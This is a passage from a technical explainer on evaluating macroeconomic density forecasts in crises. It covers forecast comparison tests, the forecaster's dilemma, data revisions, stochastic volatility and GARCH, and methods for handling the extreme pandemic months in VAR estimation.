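where f and g are the two forecast densities, and w is a weight that depends on the outcome y, after scaling by its mean and standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that the expected weighted difference is zero. With w equal to 1 everywhere, this is a Diebold-Mariano test on log scores. Other weights let a researcher emphasize the centre or a tail, but a weight on the outcome makes the score improper, just as scoring only the crisis quarters does. For crises, the unweighted version or a test on censored likelihood scores is safer.

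### Why eight quarters are too few

The normal approximation behind these tests needs many observations, and a crisis window has few. Suppose two models tie in seven of eight quarters and one scores better in the eighth. The average difference and its standard error both grow in proportion to that model's lead, so t is about 1.07 whether the lead is 1 point or 1,000, which is too small to reject equal accuracy at the usual significance levels.

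A longer sample does not remove this limit. After 40 calm quarters and one extreme quarter, the narrow forecast from the earlier scoring example trails the wide one by 58 log-score points in total, but the t-statistic is only −0.48. The test treats the extreme quarter as a single draw from an unknown distribution of such quarters, which provides little evidence about their average.

Correcting for correlation is also hard. One widely used variance estimate includes lags only up to the fourth root of n and gives the last one no weight, so it makes no correction when there are eight observations. Applying the formula above to one-year-ahead forecasts requires estimating the covariance at lag three from five pairs of quarters.

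In the financial-crisis window studied by Hiraki and colleagues, one model reduced the squared errors of one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the federal funds rate by 57 percent relative to the benchmark, yet the Diebold-Mariano p-value was 0.12. For a wage index, the same model's smaller reduction of 43 percent had a p-value of 0.04. The test depends on how consistent the improvement is as well as on its size. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which consider only whether the new model is better. A two-sided test would double them, and the wage result would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level.

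The number of tests adds to the uncertainty. For that window, they report 128 p-values, covering eight variables, eight models and two horizons. If none of the models had any advantage, about six would fall below 0.05 on average. Only three do, all for the wage index. The tests overlap too much for this comparison to be exact, but it doesn't support a general claim of significance. The 57 percent reduction in squared errors over those eight quarters is weak evidence about the next crisis.

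### Tests that allow the ranking to change

A Diebold-Mariano test can fail to detect real differences between two models' forecast performance when those differences cancel out. If model A leads by 0.4 points in half of all quarters and trails by 0.4 in the rest, the expected difference is zero, but someone who could tell the two kinds of quarter apart would gain by switching models. In *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) propose a test for this situation and compare it with earlier ones.

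| Test | Null hypothesis | Question about regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano, Amisano-Giacomini | The average difference is zero | None: is one forecast better overall? |
| Giacomini-White, conditional | The expected difference is zero given what forecasters knew | Can a known indicator predict which forecast will do better? |
| Giacomini-Rossi fluctuation | The expected difference is zero at every date | Did either forecast lead during some stretch of time? |
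| Odendahl and colleagues | The expected difference is zero in both states | Does either forecast lead, overall or on one side of an unknown threshold? |
| Model confidence set | All models still in the set are equally good | Which models can the data rule out? |

The conditional test of Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, from 2006, uses an indicator z(t) that forecasters could see when they made the forecast, such as a credit spread. For each forecast, the researcher records d(t+h) and z(t) × d(t+h). If the null is true, both have an expected value of zero. The statistic is

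n × Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

where Z̄ holds the averages of the two series and Ω̂ estimates their covariance matrix. The researcher compares it with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the test rejects, a regression of d on z shows which forecast to prefer at each value of the indicator. The theory requires a rolling sample of fixed length for estimation. It therefore compares forecasting methods, including the choice of sample length, and a rejection may reflect how well a model was estimated as much as how well it describes the economy.

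Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, requires no indicator. It repeats the average test over a window of m quarters that moves through the sample:

F(t) = √m × (average of d over the m quarters around t) / σ̂

The test rejects the null if the largest absolute value of F exceeds a critical value, which is higher than 1.96 because the largest of many statistics is often big by chance. It dates a change in ranking without using crisis dates chosen in advance. Its weakness is that the results depend on the window length. With a 40-quarter window, a lead of 1 point per quarter during an eight-quarter crisis appears as an average of only 0.2. A single extreme quarter can also look like a lasting change, because it raises the plotted line for ten years. An eight-quarter window avoids both effects but brings back the small-sample problem.

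Odendahl and colleagues model the difference directly:

d(t+h) = μ + θ × 1{s(t) ≥ γ} + error

where s is an observable state of the economy and γ a threshold. The null is that μ and θ are both zero. Researchers had often picked the threshold by eye. James Stock and Mark Watson, for example, concluded from a plot that inflation forecasts based on unemployment beat a stochastic volatility model when unemployment was more than 1.5 points from its normal level. Odendahl and colleagues instead calculate a test statistic for every candidate threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of s:

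W(γ) = n × b̂′ V̂⁻¹ b̂

where b̂ holds the estimates of μ and θ, and V̂ is their estimated covariance matrix, scaled by n. They then take the maximum or an average of W over the thresholds. The threshold has no meaning if the null is true, so the usual chi-square tables do not apply, and they simulate the critical values.

In simulations where one model's lead over another depended only on the state, the state-dependent test detected the lead more often as it grew. The unconditional Giacomini-White test and the fluctuation test rejected equal performance about 5 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. When one model had a constant lead, the Giacomini-White test was slightly more powerful than the others. The tests were also applied to forecasts of the excess return on US stocks from 1966 to 2011. A model using the gap between long and short interest rates was no better than the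 historical average overall, but it was better when GDP growth was low, which the Giacomini-White and fluctuation tests did not detect.

These results are for point forecasts, but the method also works with the log score and the CRPS. Each state must contain at least 15 percent of the sample, which limits the test's use for rare crises. In a sample of 100 quarters, for example, it cannot isolate the worst eight. A rejection also does not show which model's accuracy changed. Odendahl and colleagues suggest calculating each model's average error in each state to see whether one improved or the other deteriorated.

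The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, compares many models at once. For each model i, the researcher calculates how much worse its average score is than the average of all models in the set, and divides by the standard error:

t(i) = (average loss of i − average loss of the set) / standard error

If the largest t(i) is too big to be due to chance, the procedure removes the model with that value and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when it can no longer reject the hypothesis that the remaining models are equally skilled. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

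Hiraki and colleagues ran this procedure on nine models and 20 variables. For one-quarter-ahead squared errors over the whole evaluation period, it kept 175 of the 180 combinations of model and variable. It eliminated the benchmark for three variables, all financial. Because so few combinations were eliminated, the data can hardly distinguish the models, but this does not show that they are equally good. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) extends the procedure to comparisons within a given economic state, with financial stress tests as the main application.

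These tests do not test for changes in the economy's coefficients. Rossi explains that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Evidence of a structural break in 2008 or 2020 therefore cannot replace a comparison of scores.

### Choosing the crisis quarters without using the outcomes

The conditional tests sort quarters by what forecasters knew at the time. Sorting them by what happened next favors forecasters who always predict disaster, which is the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

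Suppose credit is tight in 20 of 100 quarters, and output shrinks in eight of those 20 and in four of the other 80. An honest forecaster matches these frequencies, giving a 40 percent chance of contraction when credit is tight and 5 percent otherwise. An alarmist gives a 90 percent chance every quarter. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Quarters scored | Honest | Alarmist |
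|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.086 | 0.714 |
| The 12 with a contraction | 0.541 | 0.010 |
| The 20 with tight credit | 0.240 | 0.490 |

Scoring only the contractions excludes all 88 false alarms, so the alarmist looks nearly perfect. Scoring the quarters with tight credit also focuses on dangerous times, but it includes the 12 such quarters without a contraction, and the honest forecaster scores better.

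The size of the distortion depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a third of the variance was predictable. When the outcome was 2 standard deviations above average, the centre of the ideal forecast averaged 0.67, which looked 1.33 too low. The extremist forecast, 2.5 higher, averaged 3.17 and looked better because it was only 1.17 too high. If nine tenths of the variance had been predictable, the ideal forecast would have averaged 1.8 and the extremist 4.3, so the ideal forecast would have looked better. Macroeconomic outcomes are much closer to the first case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes a related point about complaints that forecasters underestimated a crisis. Even a calibrated forecast will seem too mild if people check it only after extreme events.

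The bias is milder for a window such as 2008-2009, because it includes every quarter from start to end. Conditioning on an indicator that was available beforehand avoids the bias. Odendahl and colleagues used the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions in this way for forecasts of US industrial production from 1971 to 2019. Data on job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improved the forecasts when financial conditions were tight. This approach works less well for the pandemic, since no financial index at the end of 2019 could have signalled the danger in the second quarter of 2020.

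The alternative is to score every quarter with a rule that gives more weight to the tail. Lerch and colleagues did this for US growth using the threshold-weighted CRPS. The model with drifting volatility had lost its lead when only low-growth quarters counted, but it regained the lead under this rule, scoring 0.052 against 0.062 one quarter ahead. The p-values were generally higher than with the ordinary CRPS, so the evidence of a difference between the models was weaker.

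Lerch and colleagues explain this loss of power with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of their densities at every outcome. A comparison of unweighted log scores uses almost exactly this ratio, while a weighted score discards some of the information. Researchers who care about tails should therefore report a weighted score alongside the ordinary one, but should not expect it to make comparisons from a short crisis sample more conclusive.

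### First releases and revised data

Data revisions can change how models rank, depending on whether researchers score forecasts against the first estimate or a revised one. Suppose that for US growth in the fourth quarter of 2008, model A had forecast a normal distribution centred on −3 percent and model B one centred on −6 percent, both with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Model A's log score would be 0.53 higher than B's against the first estimate of −3.8 percent, but 1.28 lower against the revised figure of −6.2 percent. In a crisis window of eight quarters, one such revision could determine which model ranks higher.

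Revisions also affect the data used for estimation. Most researchers estimate a model on the latest vintage available at the forecast date, in which statisticians have revised the older figures many times and the newest hardly at all. *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty* (Clements and Galvão, 2022) compares this approach with estimation on first releases, which matches each quarter's first published figure with the earlier data as they stood at the time.

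The two approaches produce densities of different widths. If revisions add information that statisticians initially lacked, revised growth varies more than first-release growth, and a model fitted to revised data will produce densities that are too wide for forecasting first releases. If revisions mainly remove measurement error, the densities will be too narrow. For example, if growth shocks have a standard deviation of 2 in first-release data and informative revisions have a standard deviation of 1, the revised data imply a standard deviation of 2.24. Using that value to forecast first releases would lower the log score by only about 0.012 points per quarter on average, so over a long sample this difference in width matters far less than one badly missed crisis quarter.

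For US and UK growth and inflation, Clements and Galvão found that estimating on first releases significantly improved the density forecasts of constant-variance BVARs but did not help those with stochastic volatility. Their simulations suggest that stochastic volatility already compensates for some of the damage from data revisions. Part of its advantage over constant variance in real-time studies may therefore come from how those studies handle data. A second method, which models the revisions together with the economy and bases forecasts on estimates of the final figures, generally improved the density forecasts of models with stochastic volatility. These gains were mostly significant for the United States, but for the United Kingdom only at the one-year horizon.

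Major changes in data definitions can have a larger effect. Lerch and colleagues report that the uncertainty in their constant-variance forecasts rose substantially after the BEA's comprehensive revisions of 1992 and 1996, while the models with drifting volatility seemed less sensitive. A change in the slope of a running sum at such a date may therefore reflect the data revision more than the economy.

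## Volatility that drifts over time

A constant-variance model estimates a single typical shock size across calm and turbulent years, which may fit neither. Suppose shocks to growth had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for 25 years and 2 points for the next 20. A model fitted to all 45 years would estimate about 3.3 points. In the calm years, its 70 percent intervals would contain about 91 percent of outcomes. If expected growth were 3 percent in those years, it would estimate an 18 percent chance of a contraction, when the true chance was 7 percent. If the model were fitted only to the calm years, its 70 percent intervals would be too narrow once turbulence returned and would contain only 40 percent of outcomes.

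Clark expected both errors in practice, one from a sample starting in 1960 and the other from a sample starting in 1985. He points out that choosing the right sample works only if changes in volatility are rare and easy to recognize. Many economists thought the Great Moderation was permanent until the recession of 2007-2009 largely reversed it.

### Equations for changing volatility

Stochastic volatility (SV) replaces the fixed variance with one that moves every quarter. In its most common form, the shock v to a variable is

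v(t) = √λ(t) × ε(t)

log λ(t) = log λ(t−1) + ν(t)

where ε is a standard normal draw, λ is the variance of the shock and ν is a separate, normally distributed shock to volatility with variance φ. Working with the logarithm keeps the variance positive. The log variance follows a random walk, so the model's central forecast for future volatility is always its current level.

The parameter φ determines how fast volatility can drift. If φ is 0.035, a value that Clark used in setting his prior, a volatility shock of one standard deviation changes the typical size of the economic shocks by about 10 percent in a quarter. Over eight quarters, a typical change would be about 30 percent. The simulated futures include random volatility shocks as well as economic ones, so the density also reflects uncertainty about future volatility.

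In a VAR, each variable has its own drifting variance, and a triangular matrix links the shocks to one another. Because of this matrix, the forecasts can depend on the order of the equations. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (Chan, 2023), a review of these models, cites work by Jonas Arias, Juan Rubio-Ramírez and Minchul Shin, who forecast four variables with every possible ordering. The point forecasts hardly changed, but the density forecasts sometimes differed substantially. Newer versions of the model remove this dependence.

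A stationary variant pulls volatility back toward a long-run average:

log λ(t) = c + ρ log λ(t−1) + ν(t), with ρ between 0 and 1

The closer ρ is to 1, the longer a rise in volatility lasts. Short macroeconomic samples make ρ hard to estimate, so Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models*, used tight priors to hold it near 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5.

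The main alternative to SV is GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which is common in finance. It computes the next variance h directly from the latest squared error and the latest variance:

h(t) = a₀ + a₁ v(t−1)² + a₂ h(t−1)

GARCH has no separate volatility shock, so its coefficients and past errors exactly determine the variance of next quarter's shock. An SV model has to estimate that variance.

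### After one large error

Suppose that the GARCH equation is

next variance = 0.2 + 0.2 × squared error + 0.75 × variance

and that the variance starts at its long-run average of 4, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Growth then comes in 8 points below the forecast. The next variance is 0.2 + 12.8 + 3 = 16, so the standard deviation doubles to 4. The coefficients on the squared error and the variance add up to 0.95, which means that the model expects only 5 percent of the excess variance to disappear each quarter. Four quarters later, it still expects a standard deviation of about 3.7.

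The table shows how long such a doubling lasts under each model. The durations for the SV models assume no further shocks to volatility.

| Model | Next quarter | Four quarters later | Eight quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV, random walk | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GARCH | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| SV, stationary, ρ = 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| SV, stationary, ρ = 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| SV, stationary, ρ = 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

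The wider density can improve or worsen the forecast's score, depending on the next outcome. The log scores below compare the GARCH forecast with one that keeps the standard deviation at 2.

| Outcome | Fixed standard deviation of 2 | GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis quarter, error of −8 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Next quarter, turbulence continues, error of −6 | −6.1 | −3.4 |
| Next quarter, calm returns, error of −1 | −1.7 | −2.3 |

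GARCH doesn't help in the first crisis quarter, because its variance responds only to past errors. After that, it gains 2.7 points if the turbulence continues and loses 0.6 if it doesn't. If the true standard deviation next quarter will be either 2 or 4, forecasting 4 has the better expected log score whenever the chance of continued turbulence is above about 28 percent. Bad quarters followed one another in the financial crisis, so the wider forecast was a good choice. In the pandemic, extreme values were often brief, and persistent volatility then left the densities too wide.

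The density also narrows slowly after a false alarm. If errors return to their usual size immediately, the GARCH variance falls over the next four quarters from 16 to an average of 7.8. The standard deviation is then 2.8, still 40 percent too high.

An SV model responds less mechanically, because a large error can be an unusual draw at the old volatility or an ordinary draw at a higher one. Suppose, for simplicity, that before the crisis quarter the model assigns a 90 percent probability to a standard deviation of 2 and a 10 percent probability to one of 4. An error of −4 raises the probability of high volatility only to 20 percent, while an error of −8 raises it to 96 percent.

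This uncertainty improves SV's score somewhat even in the first crisis quarter. Mixing the two possibilities gives a density with fatter tails, whose log score is −6.6 for the error of −8, compared with −9.6 for the fixed standard deviation of 2. The gain is limited by how much probability the model gave to high volatility before the crisis.

### Why turbulent quarters count for less in the coefficients

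Changing volatility also affects the centre of the forecast. When the variance is constant, every quarter has the same weight in estimating the coefficients. With SV, each quarter's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. For a single coefficient b linking an outcome y to a predictor x, both measured as deviations from their averages, the estimate without a prior is

b = Σ [x(t) y(t) / λ(t)] / Σ [x(t)² / λ(t)]

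Suppose that the effect of last quarter's growth on this quarter's is 0.3 in 40 calm quarters, when last quarter's growth is typically 2 points from its average. In two crisis quarters, last quarter's growth was 8 points below average, and the data from those two quarters alone imply an effect of 0.8. If all quarters are weighted equally, the estimate is 0.52, because growth so far from its average gives the two crisis quarters almost as much influence as the other 40 combined. If the model assumes that the shocks in the crisis quarters have four times the variance, it gives those quarters a quarter of the weight, and the estimate falls to 0.38.

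This weighting improved many of Clark's point forecasts. Adding SV to his BVAR with an expanding sample lowered the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared forecast error) of its one-quarter-ahead forecasts by 7 percent for GDP growth and 16 percent for the federal funds rate. But in his single-variable models for growth, SV made the point forecasts about 2 percent worse.

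### Clark's results for 1985-2008

The table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside Clark's 70 percent intervals for four US variables. The intervals come from BVARs with the same priors, estimated on an expanding sample.

| Variable | Constant, one quarter | SV, one quarter | Constant, one year | SV, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 88.4 | 70.5 | 80.4 | 69.6 |
| Unemployment | 86.3 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 67.4 |
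| Inflation | 84.2 | 69.5 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 57.6 |

One quarter ahead, SV brought coverage almost exactly to 70 percent for three of the variables. One year ahead, its intervals were too wide for inflation and seemed too narrow for the interest rate, although the interest rate result could be due to chance.

Clark found the same pattern after converting the PIT values into errors that should have a variance of 1 if the densities have the right width. The variances ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 for the constant-variance model, so its densities were much too wide. With SV, the variances ranged from 0.85 to 1.03. SV corrected most of the error in width, but the model still tended to miss interest rates in the same direction several quarters in a row. The correlation between interest rate errors in successive quarters was 0.49, down from 0.67.

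Clark reports log scores on a scale where lower is better. Judging by the size of his figures, this scale appears to be minus twice the log score defined earlier. If so, adding SV to a rolling-sample BVAR improved the joint log score for all four variables by about 0.59 points per quarter at the one-quarter horizon and 0.40 at two quarters. The gains of 0.18 at one year and 0.32 at two years were not statistically significant. The federal funds rate had by far the largest gain of any single variable.

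A rolling sample is a cruder way to adapt to changing volatility. Replacing the expanding sample with a rolling one improved the constant-variance model's joint score by only about 0.12 points on the same scale. By about the late 1990s, most of the turbulent years had dropped out of the rolling sample, and the intervals it produced were similar to the SV model's. The SV model's advantage in interval width therefore came largely from adapting to the Great Moderation sooner.

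These results provide little evidence about forecasting in a crisis. Of the 95 quarters that Clark scored at the shortest horizon, only the last three were in 2008, and the evaluation ended just before the steep fall in output in the fourth quarter. In his forecasts from the third quarter of 2008, SV was beginning to respond. Its bands for unemployment, inflation and the interest rate were wider than those of the rolling constant-variance model, but its bands for GDP growth were about the same width.

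### The financial crisis in US and UK data

Clark and Ravazzolo extended the evaluation to the second quarter of 2011 for the United States and the end of 2010 for the United Kingdom, where their forecasts began in 1990. They also compared SV with other ways of modelling volatility. The next table gives the CRPS of their US models one quarter ahead, divided by the CRPS of a constant-variance VAR, so values below 1 are better than the VAR. In the version with fat tails, an extra random factor for each quarter makes large shocks more common.

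| VAR with | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Short-term interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV, random walk | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| SV, stationary, ρ near 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SV and fat tails | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| SV and drifting coefficients | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| GARCH | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

Random-walk SV was best or close to best for every variable except the interest rate, where drifting coefficients helped. GARCH was never better than constant variance in these VARs. GARCH was more competitive in single-variable models, and for the US interest rate it beat SV, lowering the CRPS by 24 percent compared with 6 percent for SV. Its poor results in the VARs may be partly because the larger model is harder to estimate.

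Clark and Ravazzolo report averages for the years up to 2007 and for the full sample. Multiplying each average by its number of quarters, subtracting the earlier total from the full-sample total, and dividing by 14 gives the average for the 14 quarters from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. The table shows the results for the log-score gain of the random-walk SV model over the constant-variance VAR, one quarter ahead.

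| US variable | 1985-2007 | 1985 to mid-2011 | Implied, 2008 to mid-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Inflation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

For growth and unemployment, the log-score advantage of SV came entirely from the years before 2008. Clark and Ravazzolo explain why using individual quarters from 2006 to 2010. The SV model had narrower densities when the crisis began, so some of the worst outcomes were further out in its tails, and the constant-variance model scored better for a few quarters. The SV model regained the lead once its volatility estimates had risen enough. The gain of about zero is therefore an average of early losses and later gains.

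The CRPS gives a different result for the same forecasts. For US growth, SV lowered the CRPS by 11 percent before 2008 and, by the same subtraction, by about 20 percent afterwards. More accurate point forecasts help to explain the difference. The SV model's root mean squared error was about 4 percent lower than the constant-variance VAR's before 2008 and about 17 percent lower afterwards. The CRPS rewards this accuracy, but the log score heavily penalized the narrow densities when the forecasts still missed by a large margin.

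Clark and Ravazzolo computed the log score with the normal approximation described earlier, which discards fat tails and so may have made SV look worse than it was. In the simplified example above, the approximation lowers the log score for an error of −8 from −6.6 to −7.9. The effect on their comparison is unknown, but it would be largest in the quarters that lowered SV's score most.

The UK results were more extreme. Up to 2007, SV improved the log score for growth by 0.48 points one quarter ahead and by 0.35 points one year ahead. Over the full sample, the one-quarter gain fell to 0.36, which implies a loss of about 0.36 points per quarter from 2008 to 2010. The one-year gain became an average loss of 1.19 points, even though the full sample includes many calm years. On the CRPS, SV was still 5 percent better than constant variance one year ahead, down from 15 percent before the crisis.

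Losses were largest at the longer horizons because forecasts made in calm 2007 projected low volatility a year or more ahead. They were smaller when volatility was modeled as stationary. With ρ near 0.8, the full-sample loss for UK growth one year ahead was only 0.16 points. For US unemployment two years ahead, random-walk SV trailed constant variance by 0.71 points, while the stationary version trailed it by 0.05. This is probably because the stationary model projects that volatility will return to its average over the whole sample, which was higher than its level in 2007. In the calm years, however, the stationary version gained only 0.13 points for UK growth one year ahead, compared with 0.35 for the random walk.

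### Stochastic volatility in structural models

Unlike VARs, dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive the relationships among variables from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave. Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, added SV to a small DSGE model. They let the volatility of shocks to technology, government spending and monetary policy drift, but held the variance of shocks to the central bank's inflation target constant.

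They forecast US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from the last quarter of 1991 to the first quarter of 2011. One quarter ahead, the constant-variance model's 70 percent intervals contained 86 to 89 percent of outcomes. The intervals from the model with random-walk SV contained 73 to 76 percent, and those for growth were on average 31 percent narrower than the constant-variance model's.

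Diebold and colleagues also tried a version with a single change in volatility at the end of 1984. Its coverage for growth was as good as SV's, which suggests that allowing for one large fall in volatility was enough to correct most of the excess width. The two approaches performed differently in the crisis. The table shows average log scores one quarter ahead. The figures from 2008 onward are calculated from the rounded averages published for the shorter and longer samples, so they are accurate to roughly a tenth of a point.

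| Log score (higher is better) | Constant variance | One break in 1984 | SV, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, late 1991 to 2007 | −1.02 | −0.73 | −0.82 |
| Growth, 2008 to early 2011 | −1.6 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| All three variables, late 1991 to 2007 | −5.91 | −6.14 | −5.61 |
| All three variables, 2008 to early 2011 | −8.9 | −12.6 | −9.3 |

The model with one break scored best for growth in the calm years but worst from 2008, because its estimate of volatility after 1984 could adjust only slowly. Stochastic volatility removed only part of this loss. The constant-variance model scored best in the crisis years, both for growth and for the three variables together.

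Diebold and colleagues attribute the model's lead in the last quarter of 2008 to the observations from before 1984, which kept its estimated shocks large. Those observations had made its densities too wide for most of two decades, but they also made the collapse look less improbable. The lead may have been luck, since the model had no information that turbulence was about to return. It may also be a reason to keep some memory of past turbulence in a forecast, as the stationary SV models do. Thirteen quarters are too few to show how much of that memory is worth keeping if it makes densities too wide in calm years.

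Diebold and colleagues averaged the exact conditional densities across simulations, so the objection about normal approximations does not apply to their results. Their results are similar to those of Clark and Ravazzolo, which suggests that SV's early losses in the crisis were real, at least for growth.

Better estimates of volatility could not fix the DSGE model's forecasts at longer horizons. For the three variables together, constant variance beat stochastic volatility (SV) one and two years ahead, even in the sample ending in 2007. Forecasts of the federal funds rate were often centred on the wrong value, an error that an overly wide density can partly hide. SV narrowed the densities, and two years ahead its 70 percent intervals contained only 59 percent of interest rates in that sample, with the misses clustered together. Diebold and colleagues explain that small DSGE models do not capture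 how long movements in macroeconomic variables last, and that SV cannot correct this.

### Recent comparisons

Recent studies often start with a model that has stochastic volatility (SV) and test additions to it. For example, Hiraki and colleagues use a large VAR with SV as their benchmark, so their results do not measure the value of SV itself.

*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) tests one such addition on UK data from 1975 to the early 2020s. The two models compared here both let volatility affect the forecast mean, and one also lets skewness, the balance between upside and downside risk, change over time. They are judged by a CRPS that gives more weight to unusually high values, and lower scores are better. For output growth, adding changing skewness lowered the score by 14 percent in 1993-2007 but raised it by 2 percent in 2007-2012 and by 3 percent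 from 2020 to mid-2021. For inflation, it lowered the score by 30, 23 and 31 percent in the same periods. Whether changing skewness helped thus depended on the variable as well as on the crisis, and for growth this score reflects the risk of an unexpectedly strong recovery more than the risk of a collapse.

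## Dropping or rescaling the pandemic months

A stochastic volatility model estimates from the data when shocks became larger. In 2020 forecasters already knew when this had happened, so several researchers specified the abnormal months themselves and treated them separately in the estimation. Forecasters can do this within an ordinary constant-variance VAR.

### How a few months distort the estimates

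When a model assumes constant error variance, an observation's influence on a coefficient grows with the square of the predictor's distance from its average. In a sample of 240 quarters where growth is typically 4 points from its average, the estimated effect of last quarter's growth on this quarter's might be 0.3. Adding one observation like that of mid-2020, when growth went from 35 points below average to 36 points above it, would lower the estimate to −0.02.

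Real models behave in much the same way. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, estimated a quarterly VAR for six US variables, first with data to the end of 2019 and then with data to early 2022. In the constant-variance version, the coefficient of employment on its own previous value fell from 1.28 to −0.12. The average correlation of unexpected movements in unemployment with those in employment, consumption and output went from −0.37 to −0.91, because all four variables had moved sharply at the same time in 2020. With data to the end of 2020, the model's employment forecasts oscillated. With data to early 2022, the oscillations had faded, but the model projected that GDP would stagnate in the long run.

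The pandemic months can also distort the prior. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used a monthly US model of employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, and estimated from the data how tightly the prior constrained the coefficients. When they treated March, April and May 2020 as ordinary months, the estimated prior became much looser, because only a large change in the coefficients could fit such extreme data. The resulting dynamics were explosive, meaning that the effects of a shock grew over time instead of dying out. An effect that grows by 5% a month, for instance, more than triples in two years. Lenza and Primiceri considered the results too unreasonable to print.

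Hartwig found that the prior can also become too tight. The usual Minnesota prior is scaled by each variable's volatility, so that it doesn't matter whether the data are in decimals or percentage points. The pandemic raised the standard volatility estimate for employment about 6.5 times, which cut the prior variance of the employment coefficients by a factor of 42. This weakened the links between employment and prices. It happened to help forecasts of output and jobs early in the pandemic, when most models overshot, but it kept a 20-variable model from picking up the rise in inflation in 2021. Hartwig instead based the volatility estimate on medians, which a few extreme quarters hardly change.

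### Leaving the worst months out

The simplest fix is to exclude the extreme months from the estimation. Schorfheide and Song (2021) tested this in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, publicly posting new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Their model combines eight monthly series with three quarterly ones, including GDP. The model is monthly, so it treats monthly GDP as unobserved and requires its three-month average to match the published quarterly figure.

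The estimation sample ended in January 2020, but each forecast started from the latest data, so the extreme months affected the forecasts' starting points but not the parameter estimates.

The first forecasts understated the downturn. At the end of April 2020, the median forecast was for second-quarter GDP to fall 2.8 percent from the previous quarter, but it fell 9.4 percent. The model forecast an unemployment rate of 5.2 percent, but the actual rate averaged 13.1 percent. A month later, once the data included the April collapse, the forecasts were too pessimistic. The model projected that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. GDP returned to its December 2019 level over that period, and unemployment fell below 6 percent. The median forecasts in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* were much closer to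 the outcomes.

The May error occurred even with sound coefficients, because the model was estimated on past recessions, which had lasting effects, and so it projected a lasting effect from April's enormous shock too. Adding the spring data to the estimation increased the error. The median path for GDP then dropped more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20 percent when the sample ended in January.

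From July 2020 the model did about as well as the survey, and its forecasts of GDP and industrial production over the following year were more accurate. Both missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Schorfheide and Song attribute the improvement to the slow lifting of restrictions, which made the rest of the downturn more like earlier ones. They compared plots rather than computing scores because they had only 17 sets of forecasts and six surveys. Their evidence is therefore stronger on the centre of the forecasts than on the width.

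For later work, Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only March to June 2020 and using all the data after that. They still call this approach "promising" in the journal version (2024).

### Rescaling the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but allow their shocks to be larger. In the notation used earlier, again without intercepts, their model is

X(t) = B X(t−1) + s(t) C ε(t)

where s(t) is 1 in every month before March 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own value of s. Dividing both sides by s(t) gives

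X(t)/s(t) = B X(t−1)/s(t) + C ε(t)

The shocks in this second equation have the same variance in every month, so any standard method can estimate B and C from the divided data. A month's squared errors now have 1/s² of their usual weight. In the single-coefficient example above, using a factor of 10 for the extreme quarter would move the estimate from −0.02 back to 0.296.

The factors themselves also have to be estimated. If B and C were known, the most likely value of s for a month with n variables would satisfy

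s² = (sum of the n squared errors) / n

where the errors are measured in ordinary standard deviations and adjusted for their usual correlations. The factor is therefore roughly the typical size of that month's surprises. Lenza and Primiceri's estimates peak near 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. The April data then have about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month, which is close to leaving them out. The responses to an unemployment shock were accordingly very similar to those from a model estimated without the three months.

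One factor applies to all variables in a month, which is a strong assumption. If two variables out of six miss by 100 standard deviations and the other four by 1, the formula gives a factor of 58, and those four lose nearly all their weight too. Lenza and Primiceri defend the common factor as an approximation for a period when all variables had record movements. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023) objects in *Pandemic Priors* that some did not. The S&P 500 stock index, for example, fell by 19 percent in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008.

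After May 2020, s moves back toward 1. If ρ is the share of the excess that remains from one month to the next, then k months after May

s = 1 + (s for May − 1) × ρᵏ

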